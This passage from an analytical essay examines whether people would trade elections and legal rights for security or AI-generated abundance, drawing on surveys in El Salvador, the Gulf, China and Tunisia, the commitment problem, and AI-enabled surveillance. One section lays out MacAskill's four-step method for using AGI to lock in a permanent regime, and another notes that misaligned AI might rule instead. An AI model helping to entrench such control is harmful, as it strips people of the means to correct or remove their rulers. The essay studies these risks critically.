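These governments made concessions on money but not on power. Saudi Arabia tripled its value added tax in 2020, when oil prices collapsed again, without offering elections. We can't conclude that Saudis didn't want elections, because public protest is illegal there. Kuwait is more informative because its parliament was the strongest in the region, and voters used it to punish austerity. In May 2024 the emir suspended that parliament for up to four years, blaming political deadlock, and Kuwaitis held no large protests. They may have shared his frustration or seen no point in resisting.

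Qatar is the only one of these countries where citizens recently voted on giving up an election. In 2021 they elected two-thirds of an advisory council for the first time. The emir then proposed to appoint all its members, arguing that the election had divided families and tribes. In a referendum in November 2024, 90.6 percent of voters approved the change, according to official results. The council had little power, so Qataris gave up far less than they would have by ending elections to a parliament that could replace the government. No organised campaign argued for keeping the elections.

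### China: growth, monitoring and what people know

Most Chinese people never had free national elections to give up. They have lived under one-party rule since 1949, with censorship and, more recently, extensive digital monitoring. The World Bank estimates that nearly 800 million people in China escaped extreme poverty over four decades. Harvard researchers interviewed more than 31,000 people between 2003 and 2016, and by the end more than nine in ten said they were satisfied with the central government. The China Project's *Do Chinese people support their government?* gives several reasons why such figures may not reflect how well the government performs.

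Social credit is the part of the bargain most relevant to AI. It is a collection of government blacklists, local pilot schemes and company ratings that reward or punish people for their conduct. For example, someone who ignores a court order to repay a debt can lose the right to buy plane tickets. In 2018 the political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed about 2,200 Chinese internet users. Eighty percent approved of social credit and 1 percent disapproved, and richer, better-educated and urban people approved most.

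That last result is surprising, because CSIS's *Public Opinion in China* reports research by Pan and Xu that found wealthier and better-educated Chinese people were more likely to hold politically liberal views. They may see social credit as protection against fraud and bad debts rather than as a political instrument. They also have the most to gain from good ratings.

Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao gave 750 students in three Chinese regions different descriptions of social credit to test whether approval depends on what people know. Students who read that the state could use it for repression supported it significantly less than the others. Reading that it helps to maintain social order did not raise support, perhaps because official media had already told everyone this. In a separate national survey, people who had learned about social credit from state media viewed it more favourably. Students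 are not typical of the country, and the effect of one text may fade. But the experiment suggests that part of the approval came from not knowing about the potential for repression, as in El Salvador, where many people didn't know which rights they had lost.

Opposition to the bargain became visible in China in late 2022. For almost three years the government had offered protection from COVID-19 if people accepted strict lockdowns and constant tracking through phone apps. On 24 November, ten people died in a fire in an apartment building in Ürümqi, and many people blamed lockdown barriers for trapping them. Within days, protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and dozens of universities. Some protesters in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping to resign, while others held up blank sheets of paper to mock the censors. On 7 December the government abandoned most of the restrictions. The protests probably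 hastened the decision, although the virus was already spreading out of control and the lockdowns were damaging the economy.

The episode shows that years of compliance don't guarantee lasting support, and that a government can repair a bargain by dropping its most hated term and keeping the rest. Police stopped people to search their phones and traced some of the protesters, so the system that had monitored infections also helped identify them.

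China's weakening growth is a slower test of public support. In surveys by Martin Whyte, Scott Rozelle and colleagues, the share of Chinese people who said their family was better off than five years earlier fell from about three-quarters in 2014 to about four in ten in 2023. More also blamed poverty on an unfair system. The researchers did not ask whether people would prefer another form of government. Disappointment with the economy has not so far produced a movement for elections.

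### Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia

Markus Loewe and Holger Albrecht asked about the trade more directly. Their nationally representative surveys in Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia compared three things a state can provide: protection from violence, services such as schools and health care, and participation in politics. Many respondents were prepared to go without participation if the state delivered services or security. As with the World Values Survey question on freedom and security, we can't tell from the answers how much people wanted in return. Governments in these countries had also long failed to deliver services, so respondents may have judged political participation by what it had achieved so far.

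Tunisia, the most successful democracy to emerge from the Arab uprisings, provides a real example. Its economy had stagnated, and when President Kais Saied suspended parliament in July 2021, crowds celebrated. A year later, 94.6 percent of voters approved a constitution that gave him far more power, but only about 30 percent of registered voters took part. In 2024 he won re-election with about 90 percent of the vote on a similar turnout, after the authorities had jailed or disqualified most serious rivals. The economy did not recover as his supporters had hoped. Low turnout suggests that much of the early enthusiasm had become indifference, but by then an unhappy majority had no easy way to remove him.

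### How much of the reported support is fear?

People who fear punishment may tell an interviewer that they support the government when they don't. In El Salvador in May 2026, 56 percent thought that someone who criticised the government publicly was likely to suffer for it, and half had become more careful about sharing political opinions. Yet 60 percent said they had no fear of intimidation themselves, though frightened people might also hide their fear.

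A list experiment estimates how many people are hiding their views. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. The first group reads, say, three harmless statements and reports only how many it agrees with. The second reads the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". Because no one says which statements they agree with, a person can leave out the sensitive one without the interviewer noticing. The averages then give an estimate for the whole population:

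estimated support = average count in the second group − average count in the first group

Suppose the first group agrees with 1.60 statements on average and the second with 2.25. Random division makes the groups otherwise alike, so the extra 0.65 must come from the sensitive statement, meaning 65 percent agree with it. If 92 percent say they support the government when asked directly, fear has inflated reported support by about 27 points.

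This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people in each group and typical variation in their counts, the margin of error would be about 8 points, compared with about 2 points if the researchers asked all 2,000 directly. The privacy is also incomplete, because a person who agrees with none of the four statements reveals that they don't support the government. Researchers therefore need to choose the harmless statements so that nearly everyone agrees with at least one. The method also fails if the longer list makes people count less carefully.

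*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* reports two such experiments on support for the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) in 2020. Support exceeded 90 percent when the researchers asked directly and was between 50 and 70 percent when they used lists. According to USC Dornsife, the California college whose researchers ran the study, direct questions overstated support by up to 28.5 points. The researchers consider even the lower figures an upper limit, because many people worry that the government can see what they do online.

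Other experiments found much less concealment. In a list experiment in the Chinese part of the World Values Survey in 2012–13, the share who distrusted the central government was only 4 points higher than under direct questioning. In Russia, Timothy Frye and colleagues used lists to estimate Vladimir Putin's support at about 80 percent in 2015, compared with 87 percent when they asked directly. Their later experiments found larger gaps, but they warned that the list format can lower estimates for reasons unrelated to fear. Direct polls may therefore overstate support by anywhere from a few points to nearly 30, and the gap probably grows with repression.

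As a rough test of the Salvadoran polls, suppose fear inflated them by the Chinese figure of 28.5 points. Bukele's true approval would then be about 59 percent, and support for continuing the state of exception would be about 40 percent. Fear is probably weaker in El Salvador than in China, since people there readily gave their local mayors failing grades and complained about prices, although criticising a mayor is safer than criticising the president. The calculation suggests that most Salvadorans do approve of Bukele, but it is less certain that most support his emergency powers.

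A list experiment can reveal opinions that people are afraid to state openly, but not what they would think if they had heard other arguments. A Chinese student who sincerely approves of social credit because nobody has described its political uses would give the same answer in a list experiment as to a direct question.

### Support without an alternative

When Iudop asked Salvadorans what should replace the state of exception, 29 percent said there was no alternative and 27 percent didn't know. In the November 2026 newspaper poll, only 3.2 percent of respondents intended to vote for an opposition presidential candidate, and each of those candidates was unknown to at least 60 percent. Supporters of the state of exception are therefore mostly comparing it with life under the gangs. Many might prefer the same safety with fair trials, but that option isn't available. One in five Salvadorans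 suggested something like it unprompted, asking for better investigations and the restoration of human rights. Nobody knows whether that would have worked as well against the gangs.

Salvadorans also got a better deal than the people Chu and colleagues surveyed, who often had to weigh safety against elections. Bukele made the country safer and kept elections, so his 2024 victory doesn't show that Salvadorans would have given up their vote to be safe. His victory does fit the finding that people give up courts and legal protections much more readily than elections. Voters have not yet tested whether an election could remove him against his will.

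Kuwaitis and Saudis also compare their governments with other possibilities, including war in Iraq, Syria and Yemen. Support that comes from fear of a worse outcome can be sincere, but it is weak evidence that people would choose the same arrangement over a peaceful and prosperous democracy. A government that controlled advanced AI could gain support in the same way by persuading people that the only alternatives were poverty or uncontrolled AI.

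People can choose to leave a country even if their government offers them no other choice. UCA's *Resultados Generales* (2026) reports that in December 2025, 20 percent of Salvadorans wanted to emigrate the following year. Three-quarters of them wanted a higher income, and fewer than 3 percent mentioned weak legal security or poor protection of human rights. The survey left out people who had already fled and the tens of thousands in prison, who had lost the most for everyone else's safety.

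## Would the benefits last after power was given up?

In 2016, Kuwaitis could vote out members of parliament over higher petrol prices, but they lost that option when the emir suspended parliament. People who trade political power for income take a similar risk, because they give up their means of making the ruler keep paying. Political economists call this a commitment problem.

### The commitment problem

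Suppose people accept the end of competitive elections in return for three times today's average income. They give up elections immediately, while the ruler has to keep paying for decades. In the first year the ruler pays because people could still hold mass protests and officials might still change sides. Ten years later the opposition parties have dissolved, the courts no longer rule against the government, and the police know who would organise a protest. The payments cost the ruler as much as before, but stopping them is much less dangerous. Even if the ruler made the promise sincerely, nothing now forces the ruler, or a successor who never made it, to keep it.

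The same problem may explain why rich elites shared power. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Our Argument*, a chapter of their book on dictatorship and democracy, distinguish the power that laws give people, such as a vote, from the power people have when they can threaten a revolution. In nineteenth-century Europe the poor could make such a threat only occasionally, when many of them organised at once and the army could not suppress them. The elite could offer them higher incomes immediately, but would have no reason to continue once the threat had passed. Extending the vote was more convincing, because it let the people who wanted higher incomes decide on policy in later years. In 1839 the British campaigner J. R. Stephens called universal suffrage "a knife and fork question". On this account, workers were right to demand the vote instead of immediate benefits, because the vote could also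 secure benefits later. A population that gave up its vote in exchange for abundance would lose that means of securing future benefits.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), written when Acemoglu and Robinson shared the Nobel prize with Simon Johnson, contains a simple version of their model. In it, people can work in the open economy or in a less productive informal one that is harder to tax. They revolt if:

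share of the economy that survives a revolution > (1 − share of informal income the elite can seize) × (informal income ÷ open income)

Suppose a worker could earn 100 in the open economy or 60 informally, and the elite can seize half of informal income. Workers without a vote expect the elite to take everything they earn openly, so they work informally and keep 30. If more than 30 percent of the economy would survive a revolution, they would be better off revolting, so the elite gives them the vote to prevent it and they keep all 100. If less would survive, they don't get the vote and still keep only 30. Anything that makes revolt less worthwhile, such as a stronger police force, can therefore cut workers' income from 100 to 30 without changing what they can produce.

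The model doesn't imply that people always do badly without a vote. If the elite could bind itself to a promise, it would never share power, because paying people not to revolt would cost it less. A ruler's promises can also be credible without a court to enforce them. In the 1880s Germany created a basic welfare state without extending the vote. The Academy explains this by arguing that promises of future payments become credible where the poor are organised well enough to threaten the elite often. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theoretical paper on the survival of capitalism, builds on the same idea. In that paper, the elite pays exactly enough to prevent a revolt, so payments follow the threat continuously and would presumably fall if it weakened.

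Real elites are less calculating than those in the theory, and Acemoglu and Robinson accept that some people value democracy for its own sake. But the Academy reports strong evidence that democratic reforms follow economic downturns and are more likely after mass mobilisation, as the theory predicts.

### When a state no longer needs its people

Even a ruler who doesn't fear a revolution needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could remove this need. They compare states that live on AI revenue to oil states. A government that taxes wages gains when its citizens are healthy, educated and free to start companies, but one that sells oil can earn as much when they are poor, so it gets little return from spending on schools. If AI did nearly all the work, most governments could be in the same position as oil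 states. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because oil wells still need some workers and eventually run dry.

They suggest watching where states get their money. Oil provides about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Corporate taxes, the most likely way for governments to collect AI profits, made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022.

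Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a wider version of this process that doesn't require anyone to break a promise. They argue that societies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and states need human labour. Citizens pay most taxes. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats their families risks losing their loyalty. Human judges and officials interpret the law. If AI systems take over these tasks one by one because they are cheaper or better, each change may look sensible while people's influence over society declines. Crime might fall and public services improve at the same time. Elections could continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems for advice on what the law is and how to change it.

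In the commitment problem, a ruler decides to stop providing the promised benefits, but Kulveit and colleagues describe how a democracy that never accepted any bargain could drift to the same outcome. Their argument is based on incentives, and nobody has yet observed a state that runs without human labour.

Oil states are the nearest test of whether rulers neglect people they don't need, and researchers disagree about them. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) reviews dozens of studies and concludes that oil's most robust political effect is to make autocracies less likely to become democracies. No country with a high oil and gas income has successfully democratised since 1960. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2007) tracked individual countries over time and found no such effect, which suggests that oil-rich autocracies may differ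 from other countries for reasons that predate oil. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2012) re-examined that analysis and found a pronounced effect since about 1980. Ross's 2013 review also notes that researchers have not agreed on how oil produces these effects, so even a robust link wouldn't prove this kind of neglect.

Some rulers with oil money have treated their people well. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each country from the 1970s. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers in such states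 spend on welfare mainly because of the threats they face. This comparison supports the commitment problem more than the intelligence curse, because both countries had the same kind of revenue but only one ruler spent it widely.

### Surveillance and welfare spending in China

If rulers provide benefits because they fear revolt, better surveillance should lead them to provide less. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) tested this in China. A dictator who can't tell committed opponents from mild critics has to please everyone, for instance with welfare and hospitals, to keep the critics from joining a protest. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, police can arrest them, and the government can spend less on everyone else.

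China's Golden Shield Project reached different places at different times, which made it possible to test its effects. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations, and about 40 of some 320 prefectures had finished it by 2005. The second phase installed street cameras in about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Xu compared how spending changed after the first phase in the counties of the prefectures that had finished it by 2005 and in the rest of the country. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Their trends in security spending and political arrests were similar before the systems arrived.

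| Outcome | Phase | Estimated effect of the surveillance system |
|---|---|---|
| Public security spending | First | 3.6 to 11.6 percent higher |
| Welfare spending | First | About 31 million yuan a year lower per county |
| Agricultural spending | First | About 10 million yuan a year lower per county |
| Education spending | First | No clear effect |
| Political prisoners | Second | About 0.1 more per county each year, compared with an average of 0.13 |
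| Hospital beds | Second | 2.4 percent fewer |
| Welfare centres and school pupils | Second | No clear effect |

"Lower" in this table means spending grew more slowly than elsewhere, not that the government cut it. The range for security spending comes from two statistical models that Xu treats as upper and lower limits. A simple budget squeeze doesn't explain the results, because the shortfall in welfare, education and agriculture was about 60 percent larger than the rise in security spending.

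The evidence on welfare is weaker than the evidence on arrests. The spending data end in 2007, only two years after the first phase, and Xu can't rule out that better information let officials direct benefits to fewer, better-chosen people. The gap in arrests between pilot counties and the others had closed by 2017, perhaps because police had already detained most dissidents or because others had learned to hide. The surveillance systems also predate today's AI. Still, Xu shows that some local governments spent less on pleasing the public once they could watch it more closely, and people who depended on a ruler's payments would have reason to fear the same change.

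Surveillance can also fail rulers. In *State surveillance and collective dissent*, Nandong models state surveillance and finds that it can create a climate of fear but can also encourage dissent when people have access to public information. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, AI makes repression cheaper in the short run but is unlikely to be able to predict opposition on a large scale. The article describes Chinese controls as swinging between tightening and sudden loosening, as happened with the COVID-19 restrictions in 2022. If rulers can't trust their predictions, they may keep providing benefits to be safe.

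### A broken promise about data

A ruler can also break a promise to limit control, even without bad intentions. In 2020 Singapore introduced TraceTogether, a phone app and small wearable device that recorded who had been near whom, so that health officials could trace COVID-19 infections. From at least the middle of that year, several ministers assured the public that the state would use the data only for this purpose, as an opposition politician recalled in a speech published by the Workers' Party (2021).

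On 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, the minister of state for home affairs, told parliament that the criminal procedure code let police obtain any data for an investigation, including TraceTogether's (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021). The next day Malay Mail (2021) reported that police had already obtained TraceTogether data once, in a murder case. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the system, said he had forgotten about the code when he gave his assurances. According to CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*, the police could also use data from the national check-in system and from a device made for migrant workers.

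Singapore's government acknowledged its error on 8 January and promised a law limiting police use of contact-tracing data to serious offences, according to MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), a statement on the digital ministry's website. Parliament debated the bill on 2 February and passed it.

Very few people lost anything from this, and many Singaporeans may have approved of using the data to solve a murder. But the promise had been false from the start, because an older law overrode it. People learned this because a member of parliament could ask a question in public and a minister had to answer it. The government then partly backed down under criticism from citizens and an opposition party. In a country without a working parliament, police could have used the data for years without the public knowing.

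### Reasons the benefits might last

Norway is the strongest counterexample to the intelligence curse. It has saved its oil revenue in a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and it remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. In *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability*, Caselli and Tesei (2016) followed many countries as the world price of their main export rose and fell. They found that windfalls had no effect on democracies and almost none on deeply entrenched autocracies, but made moderately autocratic governments more autocratic. In Kazakhstan, for example, the president restricted political parties in 2002, after the oil price had doubled over three years.

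Their explanation is that a windfall gives a ruler more to lose by leaving office and more money to spend on staying. It implies that a secure democracy could receive AI wealth without losing its freedoms. But Norway was already a stable democracy with courts and a critical press when it discovered oil, and people who accepted conditional abundance would have given up those protections first. Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, doubts that other countries can easily copy Norway. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that good institutions made the difference. This is a fair objection to relying on any single pair of countries.

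Keeping the promise might also be cheap. Suppose AI made an economy 30 times as large as today's, and a ruler who controlled all of it paid everyone three times today's average income. The payments would take a tenth of output. Even a completely selfish ruler would keep paying if stopping created more than a one-in-ten chance of losing everything. If the economy were 300 times today's size and the payments stayed the same, a chance of more than one in a hundred would be enough. The argument weakens only when the danger to the ruler is close to zero, which effective surveillance and automated security forces might achieve.

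Drago and Laine reply that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural stopping point. A government in an arms race might want the last tenth of output for its military. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems could compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, which would make necessities expensive even if manufactured goods cost almost nothing. Even if goods were cheap, a ruler could keep paying benefits in full but ask for more in return each year, for instance by extending monitoring to private homes.

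Some rulers care about more than money and survival. They may want their people's gratitude or a good reputation abroad, or believe they owe their citizens a decent life, but their heirs may not share these motives. Governments might also compete for residents, as technology companies compete for engineers with high salaries and free meals. But companies do this because engineers earn them money, so competition for residents could fade once people were no longer productive.

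Giving citizens their own AI capital would address the problem more directly. The equal public ownership that many Americans favour in polls could take this form. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states give each person a unique key to a portion of computing power, which only that person could activate or lease to others. Citizens could then withhold computing power as workers withhold labour in a strike. A monthly payment gives them no such leverage, because the ruler can stop it and they have nothing to withhold.

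Such keys would still depend on someone enforcing them. A government that ran the data centres could replace the locks, and citizens would need independent courts to stop it, though people in Ferrer and colleagues' experiment gave up such courts for fairly modest sums. Ownership would also have to begin early. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) traces proposals for sharing income as the economy moves from using AI only as a tool to having it do all essential work. Workers could still strike for a share of the machines at the start of that path, but not at the end.

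### Do respondents assume the income will continue?

The experiments on giving up elections mostly don't address this problem. Adserà and colleagues didn't say how long the income in their invented societies would last or who guaranteed it. Chu and colleagues asked where people would rather be born and grow up, which suggests a lifetime, but they didn't say whether someone wealthier than most would stay that way.

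If respondents took the income in such descriptions as guaranteed, the compensation they required covers only the loss of elections, and people who understood that a government without elections might later stop paying would ask for more. If respondents had already considered that risk, the compensation includes some allowance for it. Adserà and colleagues concede that some may have done so, but the data can't show how many.

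The difference could be large. The person in the earlier illustration has today's average income, counted as 1, and would need an income of 2 to give up elections. Suppose the payments might stop, leaving the person with an income of 0.5. The table shows the smallest offer the person would then accept, for each of the two ways satisfaction might rise with income. The figures are calculated, not surveyed, and assume that whether the payments stop is settled once.

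| Chance that the payments stop | Smallest offer, logarithm | Smallest offer, minus one over income |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| 20 percent | 2.8 | 8 |
| 50 percent | 8 | No offer works |

Even a one-in-five risk would raise the price by 40 percent in one version and quadruple it in the other. Most people in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey on AI wealth distrusted their government, so many might think the risk is higher. The experiments gave participants no reason to consider this risk, because the income came with the invented society and nobody had promised to pay it.

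## Could a bargain that people accepted become permanent?

People who give up elections may hope that the arrangement will end, because dictators die and their governments eventually fall or change. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI, which they define as AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, could remove most of the causes of such change. The philosopher William MacAskill extends the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). If they are right, people could accept a bargain for its immediate benefits and never get a chance to end it.

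### How AI could preserve a set of rules

Finnveden and colleagues list four things that have ended past governments. Foreign powers invaded, leaders aged and died, new technologies favoured people with different values, and citizens or soldiers rebelled. MacAskill uses an imaginary constitution to show how AGI could deal with all of them. He supposes that a single country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. It would take four steps:

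1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to make enforcing it its goal.
2. Give that AGI the means to enforce it. The AGI could govern directly, or every military and police robot could obey the constitution, consult the AGI when the rules were unclear, and stop anyone from building armed AI with other loyalties.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no fire or attack destroys them all.
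4. Reload the original copy from time to time to check that the working systems, which change as they learn, still follow the original goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the American constitution means. Two countries could also use the method to enforce a treaty that neither could later break.

Enforcement might take only a small share of a rich society's income. Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme case in which every person has a loyal AGI watching them constantly. In 2022, renting computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year for each person watched. The price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and a hundredfold fall would bring the cost below $900 a year. Finnveden and colleagues think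 far less surveillance would be enough, and they point out that a very rich society could pay for stability while everyone lived in material comfort.

Finnveden and colleagues mainly argue that such stability is feasible, and say much less about how likely it is. They are most confident about a society that stays on Earth and accepts stagnation, which they think could last millions of years. They are less sure that an AGI's goals would never drift, because they know of no argument that rules out every source of drift.

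### Permanence in stages

A bargain could become permanent even if no government offered it as permanent. MacAskill describes leaders who can secure power for only ten years at first, use those years to secure another twenty, and use those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity."

A government with a 10 percent chance of falling each year has about a half percent chance of lasting 50 years if that risk never changes. If the risk instead halves every ten years, the government has a 13 percent chance of never falling. If the risk starts at 5 percent and halves at the same rate, that chance rises to 36 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but a government that is insecure at the start can still become permanent if its risk of falling shrinks fast enough.

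A popular bargain is probably most likely to become permanent if it starts as a temporary one. Voters might accept ten years of emergency rule in return for safety or income, and the government could use those years to replace officials and soldiers with loyal AI. It could then stay in power after the ten years ended, even though none of the voters had agreed to that.

### Three objections

The first objection is that societies have always changed. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted twelve years, and the Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten's attempt to replace the old gods failed soon after his death. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. The comparison shows that change can stop, but whether it would stop depends on what causes it. One cause is the death of rulers, and the evidence that Finnveden and colleagues cite on its importance is mixed. The economist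 Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing. If Sandberg is right, longer lives would make little difference on their own, and the argument that a bargain could become permanent depends on AI also preventing coups and revolts.

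Enforcement could also fail, because the constitution lasts only if its makers can give an AGI exactly the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of this problem, because a dominant government could use human-level systems and test them slowly. They also warn that failure probably wouldn't restore ordinary politics, because AI systems with the wrong goals might rule instead. Even an AGI with the intended goals would face cases its makers had not foreseen. For example, if its orders were to stay in power, obey the people and leave their beliefs alone, it could not follow all three once the people wanted a different government.

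Finally, a controlled society might still have free rivals. Caplan argues that Communist Party members in the Soviet Union lost faith partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Citizens of a controlled society could make the same comparison, though it would be less damaging if AI made both societies rich. MacAskill expects that a small lead in AI could grow until one country or alliance dominated. He also considers a world in which defence becomes so much easier than attack that no country can conquer another. Free rivals would then survive but could not liberate another country's citizens by force.

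In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill combines two processes. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and forbids change. In the other, competition among many groups gradually favours whichever values spread best. Only a takeover could grow out of a bargain between a government and its citizens. Competition could also narrow humanity's future, but it would not involve a ruler who could offer people a bargain.

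The objections make it look far from certain that an arrangement would last millions of years. They are less reassuring for the people who would live under a shorter one, since fifty years is most of an adult life.

### Can a government create its own support?

MacAskill thinks most people in a dictatorship after AGI would sincerely endorse it, because their rulers would have designed them to. He expects most new minds to be AI systems, whose preferences their makers would choose, and thinks parents or states might also be able to choose children's preferences. Rulers would presumably still need surveillance unless the design worked almost perfectly, leaving them certain that nobody would rebel.

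Nobody has designed a population in this way, but governments have long tried to shape opinion through schools and the media. To test how well censorship works in China, Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, studied about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months and gave a random group free tools to get around the state's internet controls. Nearly half of that group never used the tools. According to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, fewer than 5 percent of students who received no further encouragement used the tools to read foreign news.

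Some of the students also received newsletters about foreign news sites and small payments for answering news quizzes correctly. Their average time on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the four months of encouragement ended. About 23 percent of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access.

Reading changed their opinions. These students trusted the Chinese government about 21 percent less than students without access, expected slower economic growth and were more likely to want institutional change. When Chen and Yang ranked all the students by knowledge, beliefs and attitudes combined, the median student with access and encouragement moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. The students were no more likely to plan protests, but more of them planned to leave China for graduate school.

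The experiment supports part of the lock-in argument and undermines another. Censorship worked without blocking everyone, because most students didn't think uncensored news was worth looking for. Yet small payments permanently raised their interest, so their earlier indifference was not a fixed preference. Information also spread slowly. When one student learned about a censored event, the chance that a roommate could answer a question about it rose by only 12.7 percentage points. Chen and Yang estimate that censorship would survive if many more students got free access, but not if all of them also got the payments. Beijing students are younger and better educated than most Chinese people, so the result may not hold for the whole population.

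### Does success win support for any government?

A dictatorship that delivered abundance might not gradually win people's support. *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support* (Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues, 2023) found little evidence that living in a successful autocracy raised support for autocracy. The study used surveys of about 560,000 people in 110 countries between 1981 and 2018, and compared age groups in the same country that had lived under democracy for different lengths of time. Ten more years of democracy raised support for it by about 4 percent of a standard deviation. Almost all of the effect came from democracies that delivered growth, peace, public services or control of corruption.

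General social change could both increase support for democracy and bring it about, so the researchers ran further tests. Democracy before a person's birth had no significant effect on their views, and immigrants' views reflected how long they had lived under democracy in their countries of origin. These results strengthen the case that living under democracy itself increases support for it.

The effect is only 4 percent of a standard deviation, but Acemoglu and colleagues report that this is more than half of the gap in stated support for democracy between Hong Kong and mainland China, or between the United States and Argentina. In the experiment on invented societies, however, Argentines required far more compensation than Americans to give up elections. Stated support is therefore a poor guide to what people would demand in a bargain.

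The finding suggests that a democracy that shared the wealth from AI widely would gain support, while an autocracy that did the same might gain little. But no autocracy in the data raised most people's incomes several-fold within a few years, and frightened respondents may have hidden their views. We also can't tell from the study how people would feel about a government that controlled most of what they read.

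### A cycle of unrest and surveillance

A government that fails to win support can still prevent people from acting on their discontent. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied this in China by linking reports of local unrest to police purchases of facial-recognition AI. After unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, these purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

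It is harder to tell whether the technology reduced protest, because police buy more of it where protests are common. The researchers therefore used weather, which makes protests more or less likely for reasons unrelated to the police. Where earlier police purchases of AI were one standard deviation higher, weather that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect on protest. Where police had also bought more cameras, the effect fell by half. AI purchases by other government departments made no such difference, which suggests that the reduction came from policing and not from better local government in general.

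The purchases also helped the industry. Firms that won their first police contract after local unrest went on to release about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49 percent, many of them for commercial customers. Their chance of starting to export tripled. Unrest therefore led to purchases, which reduced later unrest and paid for better technology that the police could buy next. Departments that bought the AI also hired fewer new officers and a larger share of desk staff, so there were fewer officers on the street who could refuse an order.

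Beraja and colleagues caution that AI is not yet the main reason for China's political stability. Their data on unrest come from media reports, which censors may have shaped. However, they found similar results for protests, public demands and threats. In 2022, protests against COVID-19 restrictions spread despite the surveillance equipment.

A democracy sustains itself by performing well and loses support when it performs badly, while an autocracy can survive bad performance by limiting what people know and how easily they can act together. That makes a mistaken bargain hard to correct, because people who regretted it would find it hard to learn how many others did too.

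### When does consent count?

If most people knowingly chose control in return for abundance, some would say that nobody else has grounds to object. John Stuart Mill considered a similar choice by one person in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that society should normally let adults make decisions that affect mainly themselves, but he made an exception for people who sell themselves into slavery. Mill wrote that "it is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom," because we respect a person's decisions out of regard for their freedom, and this decision ends it.

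Robert Nozick disagreed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. On this view, respecting people means respecting even their choice to give up their freedom. They might also have good reasons for that choice, such as saving a sick child.

Mill's argument about slavery applies only partly to the bargain, because citizens without elections may still choose their work, friends and religion. His objection to a choice that rules out all later choices still applies. By that standard, people could give up elections for ten years if they were sure of getting them back, but they could not give them up permanently, however much they received in return.

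People may need a chance to reconsider the bargain even if the government rules well. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill imagined a ruler who managed everything wisely, and argued that people who had no part in public decisions would lose the ability and the desire to think about them. If he was right, people would become less able to judge the bargain the longer it lasted. His claim is hard to test, though, and a population with plenty of free time might become more thoughtful.

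#### Majorities and minorities

If 60 percent of voters accept a bargain that abolishes elections, the other 40 percent lose their right to vote without having agreed. Democracies routinely impose decisions on minorities, such as tax increases. This is acceptable partly because the losing side can try to win the next election, and abolishing elections removes that chance.

Supporters of the bargain could object that democracy is also imposed on people who don't want it, such as the minority in the three-country study who gave elections a negative weight. But opponents of elections can keep campaigning against them in a democracy, while people who want elections under a dictatorship may not be able to campaign for them. This is a reason to keep decisions reversible, though it does not show that every majority decision in a democracy is fair.

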